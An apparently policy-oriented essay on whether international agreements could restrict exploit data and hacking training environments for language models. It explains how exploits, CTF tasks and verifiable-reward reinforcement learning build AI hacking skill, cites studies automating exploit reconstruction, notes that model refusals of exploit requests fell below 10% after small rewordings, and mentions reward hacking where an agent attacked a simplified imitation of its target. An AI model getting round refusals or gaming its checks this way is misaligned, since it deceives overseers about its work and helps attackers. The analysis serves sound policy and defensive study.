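# Limiting exploit data and hacking training environments by international agreement

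## What exploit data and hacking environments are, and what a limit would have to achieve

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can find flaws in software and write attacks that exploit them. Part of this skill comes from general training in programming, and part may come from training specific to hacking. Security researchers publish attack code and explain how they found each flaw, and that text ends up in training sets. AI developers also let models practise on vulnerable targets, where a program scores every attack. An international agreement to restrict such text and practice targets might slow the growth of AI hacking skill.

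*Exploit data* means published attack code, written explanations of how attacks work, and text records of hacking sessions. A *hacking environment* is a practice target with automatic scoring. A single small security flaw can be used to produce both.

### A flaw in a telescope library

Suppose a town library lends telescopes and tracks the loans with a web program. Each borrower has a page showing their name, street address and loans, and the page's web address ends in their borrower number. The program checks that a visitor has logged in but not that the number belongs to that visitor, so anyone with an account can change the number in the address and read another borrower's page.

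The missing check is a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone make it do what its owner did not allow. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), the rulebook behind the main public catalogue of such flaws, define it more formally as one or more weaknesses that someone can exploit, causing harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. An *exploit* is code, or a sequence of inputs, that makes use of a vulnerability. In this example, the exploit is just the altered web address.

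Ana, a borrower who programs for a living, notices the number. She opens two accounts in her own name, to avoid touching anyone else's data, and writes a few lines of code that log in to one account and fetch the other's page. This is a *proof of concept* (PoC), an exploit written to show that a vulnerability is real. She sends it to the company that makes the program. The developers run it and see the wrong page come up, which convinces them of the flaw. They add the missing check and run the PoC again to test the patch, and this time the program blocks the request.

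The flaw also needs a name, so that libraries, the company and the makers of security scanners can tell that they are talking about the same thing. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, which exists to make flaws public, identifies each one by a number. People use "CVE" for both the catalogue and the number of an entry, which the CVE Program's *Terminology* flags as ambiguous. Many software makers have authority to number flaws in their own products, and the maker usually gets the first chance to do so. While the company works on the patch, Ana keeps the flaw secret under an embargo. The CVE Program leaves the terms of the embargo to the people involved, but its rules do not allow permanent secrecy. If nobody ever discloses the flaw, the body that assigned the number has to reject it.

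On the agreed day the company releases the patch and the catalogue entry. Ana posts a *writeup* on her blog, a step-by-step account of how she noticed the number, what she tried first and why that failed. She includes her code at the end, and someone copies it into Exploit-DB, a public collection of PoCs. Libraries that have not yet installed the patch are now running a program with a known hole, and a ready-made exploit for it is public. Because of this risk, people in computer security have argued for decades over how much to publish.

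A year later the organisers of a student contest take the unpatched version, add an imaginary borrower whose street address is a secret string, the flag, and ask contestants to find it. This is a *capture-the-flag* (CTF) task, an exercise in which breaking a prepared target reveals a string that proves success. A training firm builds a *cyber range*, a simulated network for practising attack and defence. It contains the telescope program, a mail server, some staff computers, and a screen where defenders can watch for intruders.

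Ana's code and writeup are exploit data. The contest task and the range become hacking environments once somebody trains a model in them. The catalogue entry is harder to classify because it describes the flaw and need not contain an exploit, yet it can be enough to start writing one. In *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to draft PoCs with six levels of background information, the lowest being only the catalogue's description. Restricting PoCs but not the catalogue would still let people use models to draft exploits from its descriptions, but restricting the catalogue would take away the list that defenders use to decide what to patch.

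### Where the material enters a model

Developers build a modern model in stages, and hacking material can enter at more than one of them. Xiaomi's technical report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a recent example. The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. The larger of Xiaomi's two models was trained on 30 trillion tokens, and the text among them came from public web pages, books, academic papers, code and scientific material. Unless somebody filters it, a collection that broad will include blog posts like Ana's, even if the developer never sought them.

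Supervised fine-tuning comes later and is much more deliberate. The developer takes a model that can already write and code, and trains it further on worked examples that it learns to imitate. Chen and colleagues matched vulnerability descriptions with exploits from Exploit-DB and fine-tuned a small open model on the result. Much of the public code had missing steps or no explanation of how to run it, so they had to standardise, filter and partly rewrite it before training the model on it.

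In reinforcement learning (RL), the developer gives the model a task to solve, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model towards what scored well. Xiaomi used RL on programming, office work, visual design and cybersecurity tasks. In the cybersecurity tasks, the model receives a real project's source code and a description of a known bug, and has to produce an input that triggers the bug. The bugs come from the archive of OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source software so that its maintainers can fix it. The archive holds tens of thousands of confirmed cases.

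An RL environment for hacking needs only a vulnerable program and a way to recognise a successful attack, not an exploit. So a ban on publishing proof-of-concept exploits and writeups would not by itself stop anyone from training a model this way, and a ban on hacking environments would leave blog posts about exploits in the pretraining text.

Developers also combine the stages. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) reports on a small open model for privilege escalation, which means gaining more rights on a computer than one's account allows. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on sessions recorded from a stronger "teacher" model, then trained it with RL in environments that a program generated.

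### One step of practice, with numbers

This method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the reward as the output of a rule-based check on the answer. For hacking, the check is whether the attack worked, and the result is a *verifiable exploitation reward*. The check is trivial in a CTF task because the program only has to compare the string the model submits with the flag, giving 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

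Tasks without a flag need a more carefully designed checker. The Xiaomi team points out that a large program may crash in dozens of ways, so rewarding any crash would teach the model to find the easiest one. They also found that a language model acting as judge gave different verdicts on the same PoC between runs. Their checker uses a fixed rule that accepts an input only if the resulting crash matches the one on record.

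If the telescope task were used in training, the model would get a copy of the unpatched program, a short description and some tools, and would make eight attempts, each from a clean start. Eight is a common group size (Huang and colleagues use it; Xiaomi uses sixteen). The attempts differ because a model chooses its words partly at random. In one, the model might change the number in the web address and find the flag, while in the other seven it guesses passwords or gives up.

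Training then has to turn eight scores into a direction. A widespread way of doing so, from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), is to compare each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

With one success in eight attempts, the group mean is 1/8, or 0.125. The standard deviation, which measures how far the scores spread around the mean, is √(1 × 7)/8, or about 0.33. The successful attempt gets (1 − 0.125)/0.33, about +2.65. Each failure gets (0 − 0.125)/0.33, about −0.38, so the eight values sum to zero.

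Training then makes every token of the successful attempt somewhat more likely and every token of the failed attempts slightly less likely, in proportion to these numbers. In the simplest version, a pointless command in the successful attempt gets the same +2.65 as the command that found the flag. Over thousands of tasks, pointless commands appear in both successful and failed attempts, so their credit roughly cancels out and the useful habits remain.

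If all eight attempts fail instead, every reward is 0, so no attempt scores above or below the mean. The standard deviation is also 0, so the formula would divide by zero. In practice, the group contributes no update, and the model learns nothing from it. The same happens when all eight succeed.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out how much this matters. For right-or-wrong rewards, they prove, the size of the push that a task gives the model is proportional to the group's standard deviation: 0.5 for an even split, 0.33 for one success in eight, nothing for a unanimous group. (The proof leaves aside various safeguards that real training adds.) If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of G attempts is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a companion figure,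 the average number of attempts before there is at least one success and one failure to compare, which is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1. Putting numbers into both formulas gives:

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that eight attempts teach nothing | Average attempts needed for a success and a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 3 |
| 20% | 17% | 5 |
| 5% | 66% | 20 |
| 1% | 92% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 1,000 |

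A model that makes eight attempts at each of 1,000 tasks will learn from about eight of the tasks if it solves them once in a thousand tries, and from about 992 if it solves them half the time.

Real collections of problems show the same effect, though the good data come from maths rather than hacking. Bay and Yearick applied their formula to 215,608 maths problems with recorded success rates for one small model. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would have given no signal. About 11% would have given none at any group size, because the model had always solved them or never had. ByteDance's *DAPO* (2025) tested discarding unanimous groups and sampling until the batch was full of mixed ones. Adding that step to an otherwise finished recipe raised the score on a maths competition from 42 to 50. Xiaomi's training also discards unanimous groups.

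So a set of tasks graded by difficulty is more useful for training than a set of only hard ones. Difficulty also depends on the model. Once a model has mastered a task, it learns nothing more from it, and the developer needs a harder one. The arithmetic behind the maths results isn't specific to maths. If those results carry over to hacking, a collection of the world's most feared exploits would do little to train a weak model, while student contests and flaws like the one in the telescope program would help it a good deal. This makes a limit harder to draft, because a drafter's first instinct would be to restrict the most dangerous material and leave beginners' exercises alone.

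Developers can still get a training signal from hard tasks, which weakens this conclusion somewhat. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) gives harder tasks more attempts, which takes more compute but works as long as the chance of success is above zero. *Mastermind* (2026), a method for training models to reproduce known vulnerabilities, gives partial credit for milestones, so eight failed attempts no longer all score the same. A developer can also begin by fine-tuning the model on worked examples, which raises a near-zero success rate before practice starts.

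Which material matters most depends partly on whether practice creates new skill or mostly makes existing skill dependable. *DeepSeekMath* found that after RL the model's most frequent answer was right more often, but the chance of at least one right answer among many tries hardly changed. This suggests that the model already had the skill from earlier training and that RL made it use that skill more reliably. But this was one small maths model in 2024, and I would not put much weight on the result for the far larger training runs of 2026.

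### Why anyone would limit the inputs

Banning models that can hack, in order to reduce AI-assisted break-ins, would also ban the coding assistants that programmers use every day, and no government is likely to accept that. Finding the missing check in the telescope program takes the same reading of the code whether the reader means to repair it or abuse it. Chen and colleagues mention that Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose model, identified 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. Controlling who may use a model is more practical, but only while its developer keeps hold of it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it up), anybody with suitable hardware can run it.

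Governments try to prevent bombings by monitoring sales of a few substances that bomb-makers need, rather than by banning chemistry. If AI hacking skill likewise depended on training inputs that ordinary programming skill does not require, states could restrict those inputs and leave coding models alone. Exploit data and hacking environments are the obvious candidates. In Xiaomi's training plan, for example, cybersecurity is one of four separate groups of tasks, and a developer could in principle remove it and keep the other three. A restriction on inputs would also take effect before a model exists, which matters most for models whose weights will be public.

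The weak point of the argument is the word "specific", because the same material can serve both defence and attack. The company used Ana's PoC to check whether its patch worked. OSS-Fuzz exists to get bugs repaired, but Xiaomi used its archive for training. Tests of hacking ability raise the same difficulty. *ExploitBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures how far a model gets in exploiting a known vulnerability, packages each flaw with the source code, ready-built programs, standard tools and a fixed grading rule, which together also make a hacking environment. *Mastermind* took its milestones from CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 real vulnerabilities, and used them as a training reward. If an agreement banned such packages outright, evaluators would lose the means to find out how dangerous a model is. If it allowed them for testing, it would have to police how people used them afterwards.

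An imperfect restriction can still be worth having, but it has to meet three conditions.

For a limit to work, withholding exploit data and hacking environments has to make models worse at hacking. If a model trained only on ordinary code hacks nearly as well as one with special training, the limit burdens defenders for no benefit. The drop in skill also has to be large enough to matter and hard to reverse with a little fine-tuning.

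For a limit to work, states must be able to withhold the material. The CVE catalogue alone held more than 337,000 entries in March 2026, and public exploits have been widely copied. Even successfully recalling this material would achieve little if developers could quickly generate replacements, as the privilege-escalation researchers did with their practice targets.

For a limit to work, someone must be able to detect breaches. A finished model carries no list of what it was trained on, so a state that suspects a rival of using forbidden material needs another way to check. The scale of the training offers limited help. Xiaomi put the cost of the entire RL stage for its larger model, including cybersecurity, at $2.6 million, which is a small sum for a government to hide.

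A limit must meet all of these conditions to work, though it might meet them for hacking environments but not for published text, or vice versa. The next sections cover the evidence on whether a limit could meet them, starting with the material that is already public.

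## How much exploit material is already public, and how fast it can be remade

To withhold exploit data, states would have to deal with what is already public and what anyone could rebuild after it was withdrawn. The public material is very large, but most of it is text. To turn it into a hacking environment, someone has to install the old, vulnerable version of the program and write a check that an attack worked. Until recently, that took an expert hours.

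### What anyone can download

Most CVE entries have no known public exploit. In late April 2026, *Latest Vulnerabilities with Public Exploits*, a list kept by the aggregator Exploit Intel, covered 346,880 CVE entries and 53,712 flaws with at least one exploit. It draws on Exploit-DB, GitHub, Metasploit (a toolkit of ready-made attack modules for security testers) and Nuclei (a scanner whose templates probe for known flaws). Some of the 53,712 flaws have no CVE number, so at most about 15% of CVE entries have a public exploit that Exploit Intel tracks. One flaw can have several exploits. In July, a companion page, *Exploit Database* (separate from Exploit-DB), listed 146,462 items, some of them writeups rather than code.

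Chen and colleagues cleaned up their Exploit-DB material, using a language model to do the rewriting, and had a little over 4,500 CVEs left for fine-tuning. More than a third involved SQL injection, in which an attacker smuggles commands into a website's database, or errors in handling memory. Anyone else could use a language model the same way, so the rough state of public exploits is not much of a safeguard.

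Far less of the public material can be run. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) compares sixteen earlier collections of vulnerable code. Twelve contain only labelled code samples, which can teach a program to recognise a flaw but give a model nothing to attack. The other four let the user build the vulnerable program and trigger the flaw, but only two of them include a checker. The team's system, CVE-GENIE, has since added 428 flaws, each with an exploit and a checker, and the team has put them all online.

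For bugs that show up as crashes, anyone who can build both the old and patched versions of a program can supply a missing checker with little extra work. ARVO, one of the four collections that run, automatically rebuilds bugs that Google's OSS-Fuzz service found, mostly memory errors in C and C++ programs. In CyberGym, a benchmark that builds on ARVO, an attack succeeds if it crashes the old version of a program but not the patched one.

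According to *Cyber-Zero* (2025), most CTF contests keep their targets online only briefly and do little to maintain or document them afterwards. But contestants' writeups and the files for many challenges stay on the web, and *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) uses those files as raw material. Commercial training companies keep their targets running for customers. Hack The Box advertises more than 1,500 hands-on labs and an "AI Range" that it describes as part of a reinforcement learning platform.

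| Collection | Size | Form | Automatic check of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE catalogue | 346,880 entries (April 2026) | Text | No |
| Exploit Intel's index | 146,462 exploits and writeups (July 2026) | Text and code, without the targets | No |
| Training set of Chen and colleagues | Over 4,500 CVEs | Text and code, without the targets | No |
| ARVO | 273 software projects | Runs | Not included |
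| CyberGym | 1,507 flaws | Runs | Yes |
| CVE-Bench | 36 software projects | Runs | Yes |
| CVE-GENIE's output | 428 flaws | Runs | Yes |

There are hundreds of thousands of public exploit texts but only thousands of free, ready-made targets. A limit on hacking environments would therefore begin with less material already public than a limit on exploit data would.

### What is not public

A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about or has had no time to patch. Governments, brokers and criminal groups keep zero-days secret, so outsiders cannot count them. AI developers now hold zero-days too. *Cyber vulnerabilities*, a data tracker from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports Anthropic's claim that its model Claude Mythos Preview had helped identify more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity bugs by 22 May 2026. Some of these bugs were not yet public.

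A secret flaw is valuable to an attacker because nobody has patched it, but this hardly matters for training. A model can learn much the same lesson by practising on a 2019 flaw in a 2019 version of the program. Secret exploits matter for training mainly when they show techniques that no public writeup explains, as exploits against current phones and browsers may do. Other private material is valuable because it is realistic. Software makers receive crash reports from their users' machines, security firms can record their experts at work, and armed forces run cyber ranges modelled on real networks. These organisations have little reason to publish inventories of what they hold.

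The number of private hacking environments is easier to estimate, because companies advertise them. In a press release of 21 May, Bugcrowd (2026), a firm known for organising outside hackers to test companies' software, announced "hundreds of thousands" of RL environments and said that leading developers of language models were already using them. Bugcrowd's product page, *Cybersecurity RL environments for frontier AI*, gives a lower figure of "100,000+". Both figures are sales claims, but they are at least plausible, because Bugcrowd had recently bought Mayhem Security, a company with the right tools. Mayhem grew out of automatic bug-finding work for a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, according to SiliconANGLE's *Bugcrowd launches reinforcement learning environments to train AI on real software vulnerabilities* (2026).

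Bugcrowd says that all its environments come from open-source software. The underlying code is free, so customers are paying for the building and checking. The tasks include exploiting a known flaw, finding an unknown one and patching a vulnerable program. The model starts the patching task with a working exploit. An attack environment and a defence environment can therefore contain the same program and the same flaw, and differ only in their instructions and scoring. A treaty inspector could not tell from the stored program whether it was for attack or defence.

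Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment vendors and AI developers, and report that most training tasks, across all subjects, cost between $200 and $2,000 each. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as a shared licence. At those rates 100,000 tasks would cost between $20 million and $200 million, although a bulk buyer would presumably pay far less. They also cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, by the investor Wing VC, gives a much lower estimate of Anthropic's actual spending, at tens of millions of dollars a year on coding and computer-use environments, with growth of three to five times expected into 2026.

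Barber and Denain describe coding and office work as the main areas of demand but give no figure for hacking tasks, so it is unclear how much of this money goes to cybersecurity. Purchases would also understate the total, because developers build environments themselves. Anthropic's *Research Engineer* advertisement is for a Cybersecurity RL team whose members design environments and deliver their work into production training runs. It describes the purpose as secure coding, fixing vulnerabilities and other defensive work, and lists experience with CTF contests and cyber ranges as an advantage. The company was still recruiting in September, when it posted *Research Engineer, Cybersecurity RL (Reinforcement Learning)* (2026) for its Zürich office. A ban on selling hacking environments would not affect this in-house production, and one founder told Barber and Denain that developers were doing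 substantially more of it.

### Rebuilding an exploit from what is left

Even if states removed Ana's PoC and writeup from the internet, the catalogue entry for the telescope program would still describe the flaw, and the patch would still show where the missing check belonged. Ullah and colleagues measured how well an AI system can recreate exploits from this kind of information.

CVE-GENIE is a chain of language-model agents that starts from a CVE entry, fetches the vulnerable source code, gets the program running, and produces an exploit and a checker. Other agents criticise the work at each stage and send it back for repair. In a test on 841 flaws published between June 2024 and May 2025, the system reproduced 428, or 51%, at an average cost of $2.77. The underlying models, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, had training data that ended before June 2024, so they could not simply repeat exploits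 from their training data. In a smaller trial, a successful run cost about $2 and a failed one up to $4, so the $2.77 average probably includes failures. If so, total spending was about $5.40 for each flaw reproduced.

Human experts are far slower than CVE-GENIE. Ullah and colleagues cite an earlier project in which 43 people spent more than 3,600 hours rebuilding 368 memory flaws in Linux, about ten hours each. CVE-GENIE's successes in the small trial took 18 minutes on average. This comparison somewhat overstates CVE-GENIE's advantage, since memory flaws in an operating system are harder to rebuild than many of the flaws it was given.

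It is also unclear how typical the 841 flaws were. By Epoch AI's count, the CVE Program published about 42,400 entries in those twelve months, so the test covered 2% of them. The stated requirement was public source code, but far more than 841 entries concern open-source software. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, counted 1,589 from GitHub's advisory team and the Linux project alone between January and April 2025. The researchers must have selected more narrowly in practice, and the 51% may not hold for the rest.

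Success also depended heavily on the kind of software. CVE-GENIE rebuilt 73% of the flaws in code libraries and 45% of those in web applications, but only 6 of 34 in desktop programs and 2 of 7 in mobile apps. It rebuilt 3 of 10 cases of a common memory error, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. An agreement would presumably aim at serious attacks on phones and desktop software, and there is little evidence that those can be rebuilt cheaply.

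Some of the failures had practical causes. Each flaw had a limit of $5 and 45 minutes, and 198 attempts exceeded one or the other. The system could only type commands, so flaws that required clicking through a web page were mostly out of reach. It also couldn't read proofs of concept published as images or videos. Larger budgets and the stronger models of 2026 would probably remove some of these limits.

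For a treaty, the most useful experiment is a small one in which Ullah and colleagues took information away. They chose fifteen flaws that CVE-GENIE rebuilt reliably with full information, and then removed parts of it:

| Information left | Flaws rebuilt |
|---|---|
| Everything | 15 of 15 |
| Patch and description, but no advisory or PoC | 11 of 15 |
| Advisory and PoC, but no patch | 10 of 15 |
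| Description only | 9 of 15 |

Removing the patch lowered the success rate about as much as removing the advisory and PoC. In one case the developer had added a test to check that the bug stayed fixed, and the system worked out the exploit from that test. Open-source developers cannot hide their patches, because users have to install them, so a rule against publishing PoCs would leave one of the best clues public. However, fifteen flaws is a tiny sample. The team also picked easy ones, so the success rate on ordinary flaws would likely be below 60% when the system has only a description.

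The larger test's figures conflict on how much a PoC helps. Ullah and colleagues state that 231 of the 428 rebuilt flaws (54%) had no PoC available. About 49% of all the flaws tested lacked one, which would mean that CVE-GENIE did better without a PoC than with one. But in their breakdown of the 25 most common flaw types, the rows add up to 178 successes out of 319 with a PoC (56%) and 117 out of 271 without (43%). The breakdown is more believable, and it suggests that PoCs help moderately, so removing them would slow rebuilding but not stop it.

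Exploits for hard targets cost far more. Chen and colleagues cite Anthropic's work with Mozilla on the Firefox browser, in which hundreds of runs cost about $4,000 in computing and produced two working exploits. That is roughly $2,000 per exploit, hundreds of times CVE-GENIE's average. The difference might matter to a criminal, but it would hardly matter to a government or a large AI developer.

It also matters who can do the rebuilding, because if it takes a model that only a few companies operate, those companies can refuse. In 2025, needing such a model looked like a real obstacle. Ullah and colleagues found that open models did poorly in their system, and that even o3 rebuilt none of the fifteen easy flaws without the surrounding agents. They then published the agents' code and the logs of every run, partly so that others could use them to fine-tune open models.

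By 2026 open models were at least better at drafting exploits. Chen and colleagues asked 17 models to write exploits for known flaws and had another model score the results out of 26 by comparing them with versions from Exploit-DB. On flaws that let an attacker run code remotely, Kimi-K2.5, whose weights anyone can download, scored 14.5, compared with 14.4 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 17.0 for o3. Nobody ran these exploits to see whether they worked, and the pretraining data may have included the originals, so the scores are weaker evidence than CVE-GENIE's working attacks. Refusals were also an unreliable barrier. In early tests GPT-5 refused more than 82% of exploit requests, but GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 each refused less than 10% after small changes in wording.

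### Making practice material in bulk

A developer who loses access to particular exploits could train a model on new practice material of similar difficulty instead. Researchers have automated several ways of making this material.

CTF-Dojo packages the files that contest organisers leave behind so that each challenge runs again. An expert can take up to an hour to do this by hand for one challenge. The automatic pipeline described in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* takes half a second on average, so old contest files can be turned into working environments with almost no effort.

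*Cyber-Zero* produces worked examples for supervised fine-tuning without the contest files. Language models read a public writeup and simulate the hacking session it describes, including the target's replies. Since no real program runs, the simulated replies can be wrong, with no real output to expose the error. A rule that slowed the publication of writeups would reduce the method's source material but would hardly affect someone who already had the contest files.

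Other generators need no exploit or writeup. In *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025), a program produces codebreaking puzzles, varying the details and hiding a new random flag in each, while a language model writes a cover story. A program also generated the privilege-escalation targets in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*. Such generators cannot go beyond the ideas their designers put into them, so one built to make cipher puzzles will never produce a flaw in a web browser.

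Automatic production also makes bad tasks. When CVE-GENIE could not get a program running, it sometimes built a simplified imitation and attacked that. In a trial without the critic agents, false successes rose by 47%. In training, a check that accepted such attacks would reward the model for cheating, a problem called reward hacking. Barber and Denain's interviewees named it as their most important quality concern. Several also said it was hard to make more tasks without lowering their quality.

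Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, a company in this market, that developers spend around $2,400 of computing on each task during RL training. A broken checker wastes all of that, which is much more than the few dollars CVE-GENIE spends or the difference between a $200 task and a $500 one. This would explain why developers pay for careful work when rough environments are nearly free.

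### Old exploits, new flaws and private targets

Withdrawing the old public material would be nearly impossible. Exploit-DB's maintainers publish the whole collection on the code-sharing site GitLab under a licence that lets anyone copy and share it. The CVE Program publishes its catalogue the same way on GitHub. Researchers and companies have been downloading both for years, and deleting the originals would not affect those copies. A treaty could still require AI developers to filter this text out of their training data, but that would only restrict its use, and enforcement would depend entirely on the ability to detect breaches.

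A limit on new exploit material could achieve more than one on existing material, because future exploits have not been copied yet, and the amount of new material is growing fast. Chen and colleagues put the rate of new CVE entries in March 2026 at about 248 a day, while Epoch AI counted about 190 a day for that month. Epoch AI counted 17,004 entries in October, or about 550 a day, four times as many as in October 2025. In May, Gamblin projected 65,632 entries for the whole of 2026, but Epoch AI's monthly counts add up to more than 100,000 by 21 November.

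The early part of this growth was mostly administrative. Gamblin traced it to two organisations that had begun assigning CVE numbers on a much larger scale, often to flaws already known. He expected fewer than 1% of their new entries to need urgent attention, meaning that attackers were already using the flaw or had more than a 10% estimated chance of doing so. The later growth looks different. Epoch AI points out that a large jump in reports coincided with the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April, and by October half of all new entries were rated high or critical in severity, up from 41% a year earlier. The timing does not prove that AI caused the rise, and organisations differ a good deal in how they report.

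Nearly all new flaws matter for a limit on training, including those that defenders can safely ignore. A flaw that no attacker would bother with can still make a good exercise, as the telescope program would. Gamblin's 1% would therefore be the wrong measure for such a limit.

The catalogue Exploit Intel tracked in April, plus Epoch AI's counts since then, comes to roughly 427,000 entries, almost a quarter of which date from 2026. At that pace, a rule that applied only to new exploits would soon cover a good part of the total. Such a rule might also be easier to arrange than it sounds. If AI developers and their partners find a growing share of new flaws, a small number of organisations decide whether to release an exploit along with the patch, and they could agree to withhold the exploit.

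They could not hold back the patch, or hold back the description for long, and CVE-GENIE could often recreate an exploit from those. Delaying an exploit's publication would limit training even less than withholding it. A six-month delay protects users because many will have patched by the time attackers see the exploit, but it does little to reduce the exploit's value for training a model. The stock of public exploits available for training would only lag a few months behind.

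Private high-grade environments are the scarcest of this material, at least for now. On Bugcrowd's product page, an unnamed manager at an AI laboratory says that building even a few hundred would have occupied the whole team for years. The quotation helps Bugcrowd sell its product, and it seems to conflict with the work of a university-led group that rebuilt 428 flaws for a few dollars each. Both can be true if the manager meant environments with varied targets and checkers that a strong model cannot fool. In that case, the main expense is the skilled labour of checking, and a limit on these environments would work for as long as that labour stays scarce. Ullah and colleagues had already handed part of that labour to language models in 2025.

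## Experiments that add exploit data or hacking practice to a model's training

Withholding exploit data and hacking environments only helps if training on them makes models better at hacking. The simplest way to find out is to measure how well a model hacks, train it on some of this material, and measure again. Several teams have done this since 2025, mostly with small open models, and nearly every model improved on at least one test. It is harder to tell how much they improved at real attacks, because most of the tests are contest tasks, and in one study nobody ran the exploits.

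### Drafting exploits from catalogue entries

Chen and colleagues at Cisco fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a free model that is small by current standards (about eight billion weights), on their cleaned-up Exploit-DB material, which covered 4,503 CVEs. They set aside 68 other flaws for the test. Of these, 46 allow remote code execution, which means an attacker can run their own code on someone else's machine. The other 22 are path-traversal flaws, which let an attacker open files outside the folder that a program should serve. The model received the catalogue entry, security advisories and technical data for each flaw and drafted an exploit. GPT-5.2 then scored each draft out of 26 by comparing it with an Exploit-DB version.

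After training, the average score on remote code execution rose from 6.58 to 9.38. The headline 42.5% improvement is this 2.80-point rise divided by the low starting score. On path traversal, the average fell from 13.53 to 10.18. Weighted by the number of test cases in each group, the average over all 68 cases rose from about 8.8 to 9.6, or 9%.

The scoring also gives points for much besides a working attack. The largest part of the gain on remote code execution, 0.87 points, was for "environment safety", meaning that the draft avoids destructive side effects. Documentation, worth at most one point, added 0.28. Targeting accuracy, which is worth five points and covers whether the exploit goes after the right flaw in the right way, rose by only 0.26, to 1.03. Reproducibility rose by 0.72, but a judge that only reads code cannot confirm that it would behave the same way twice. The trained model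 wrote tidier and more careful drafts, but they were still poorly targeted. Since nobody ran the drafts, the study does not show whether the model produced more working exploits after training than before. Chen and colleagues recommend that future studies use execution as the main test. They also reported the best of many training runs, which tends to make a result look better than it is.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the exploits. The stronger "teacher" model that rewrote the Exploit-DB code also added a chain of reasoning to each example. The reasoning averaged about 5,400 tokens and the finished exploit about 1,400, so roughly four-fifths of the text that Qwen3-8B learned to imitate was the teacher's reasoning. Part of the improvement may come from imitating how a better model works through problems. To separate the two effects, someone would have to train the same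 small model on an equal amount of the teacher's reasoning about ordinary programming. Chen and colleagues report that the teacher produced better training text with the original exploit as a guide than without it, so the exploits probably contributed something. A ban on Exploit-DB would remove that contribution, but developers could still use the teacher model to write training text.

The fall on path traversal is odd because the training set included 234 such flaws, more than any other type except SQL injection and memory errors. The team guesses that path traversal mostly needs simple attack patterns that a model can memorise, while remote code execution needs longer reasoning, which the training encouraged. Fine-tuning can also damage skills a model already had. Under either explanation, more exploit data does not reliably improve a model's ability at every kind of exploit.

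### Imitating solved contest challenges

Contest challenges give a clearer result because a program checks whether the model found the flag. Researchers at Amazon and Monash University trained the same Qwen3 models on two kinds of hacking session.

*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* ran two larger open models on 658 real contest challenges and kept only sessions that ended with the correct flag. Keeping at most two sessions per challenge left 486 sessions from 274 challenges. *Cyber-Zero* used simulated sessions, in which one copy of the model DeepSeek-V3 played the contestant and another played the computer. Only the second copy had read the challenge's writeup, and it could give a hint when the contestant got stuck. This produced 9,464 sessions from writeups of 4,610 challenges.

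The test covered 323 challenges from three benchmarks: InterCode-CTF (high-school level), NYU CTF Bench (university level) and Cybench (professional level). The researchers removed material from both training sets that overlapped with the benchmarks. Each figure is the share of all 323 challenges that a model solved.

| Model | No added training | 486 recorded sessions | 9,464 simulated sessions |
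|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3% | 18.9% | 23.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.1% | 25.7% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 22.0% | 31.9% | 33.4% |

The largest model went from 71 solved challenges to 103 or 108, depending on the training set. With either set, the number it solved at professional level rose by only five, from two to seven out of 40.

The real sessions were far more efficient than the simulated ones. The largest model did nearly as well with about a twentieth as many. When the researchers cut the simulated set to a tenth of its challenges, about 460, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 58.2% on the high-school tasks, slightly worse than with no added training (60.4%). Real sessions from just 274 challenges had raised the same model to 71.4%. So scarcer writeups might hold back a developer who has nothing else, but would barely affect one with a few hundred running targets. Limiting targets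 would likewise barely affect a developer with writeups, since the simulated sessions needed no targets. Because each kind of material can largely replace the other, limiting only one would probably achieve little.

As in the Cisco study, the small models were trained to imitate larger ones, but this study gives better evidence that they learned more than their teacher's habits. DeepSeek-V3, the teacher, solved 30.3% of the test challenges without added training, slightly fewer than the 32-billion-parameter model solved after imitating it. Some of the extra skill may have come from the writeups, which helped DeepSeek-V3 find solutions it would otherwise have missed. On the 40 professional tasks, however, DeepSeek-V3 solved 11 and its student solved seven.

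The CTF-Dojo team also measured how much writeups help in producing sessions by giving six models the challenges with and without a matching writeup as a hint. Writeups raised the average number of challenges solved from 168 to 217, even though only 150 of the 658 challenges had one. But the team got a similar increase without any exploit data by shuffling details of the practice targets between attempts, such as file locations and port numbers. One teacher model went from 169 solved challenges to 211, and the other from 156 to 217. Shuffling helped partly because it repaired faulty set-ups that had made some challenges impossible to solve. A developer without writeups could therefore make up much of the difference through better engineering.

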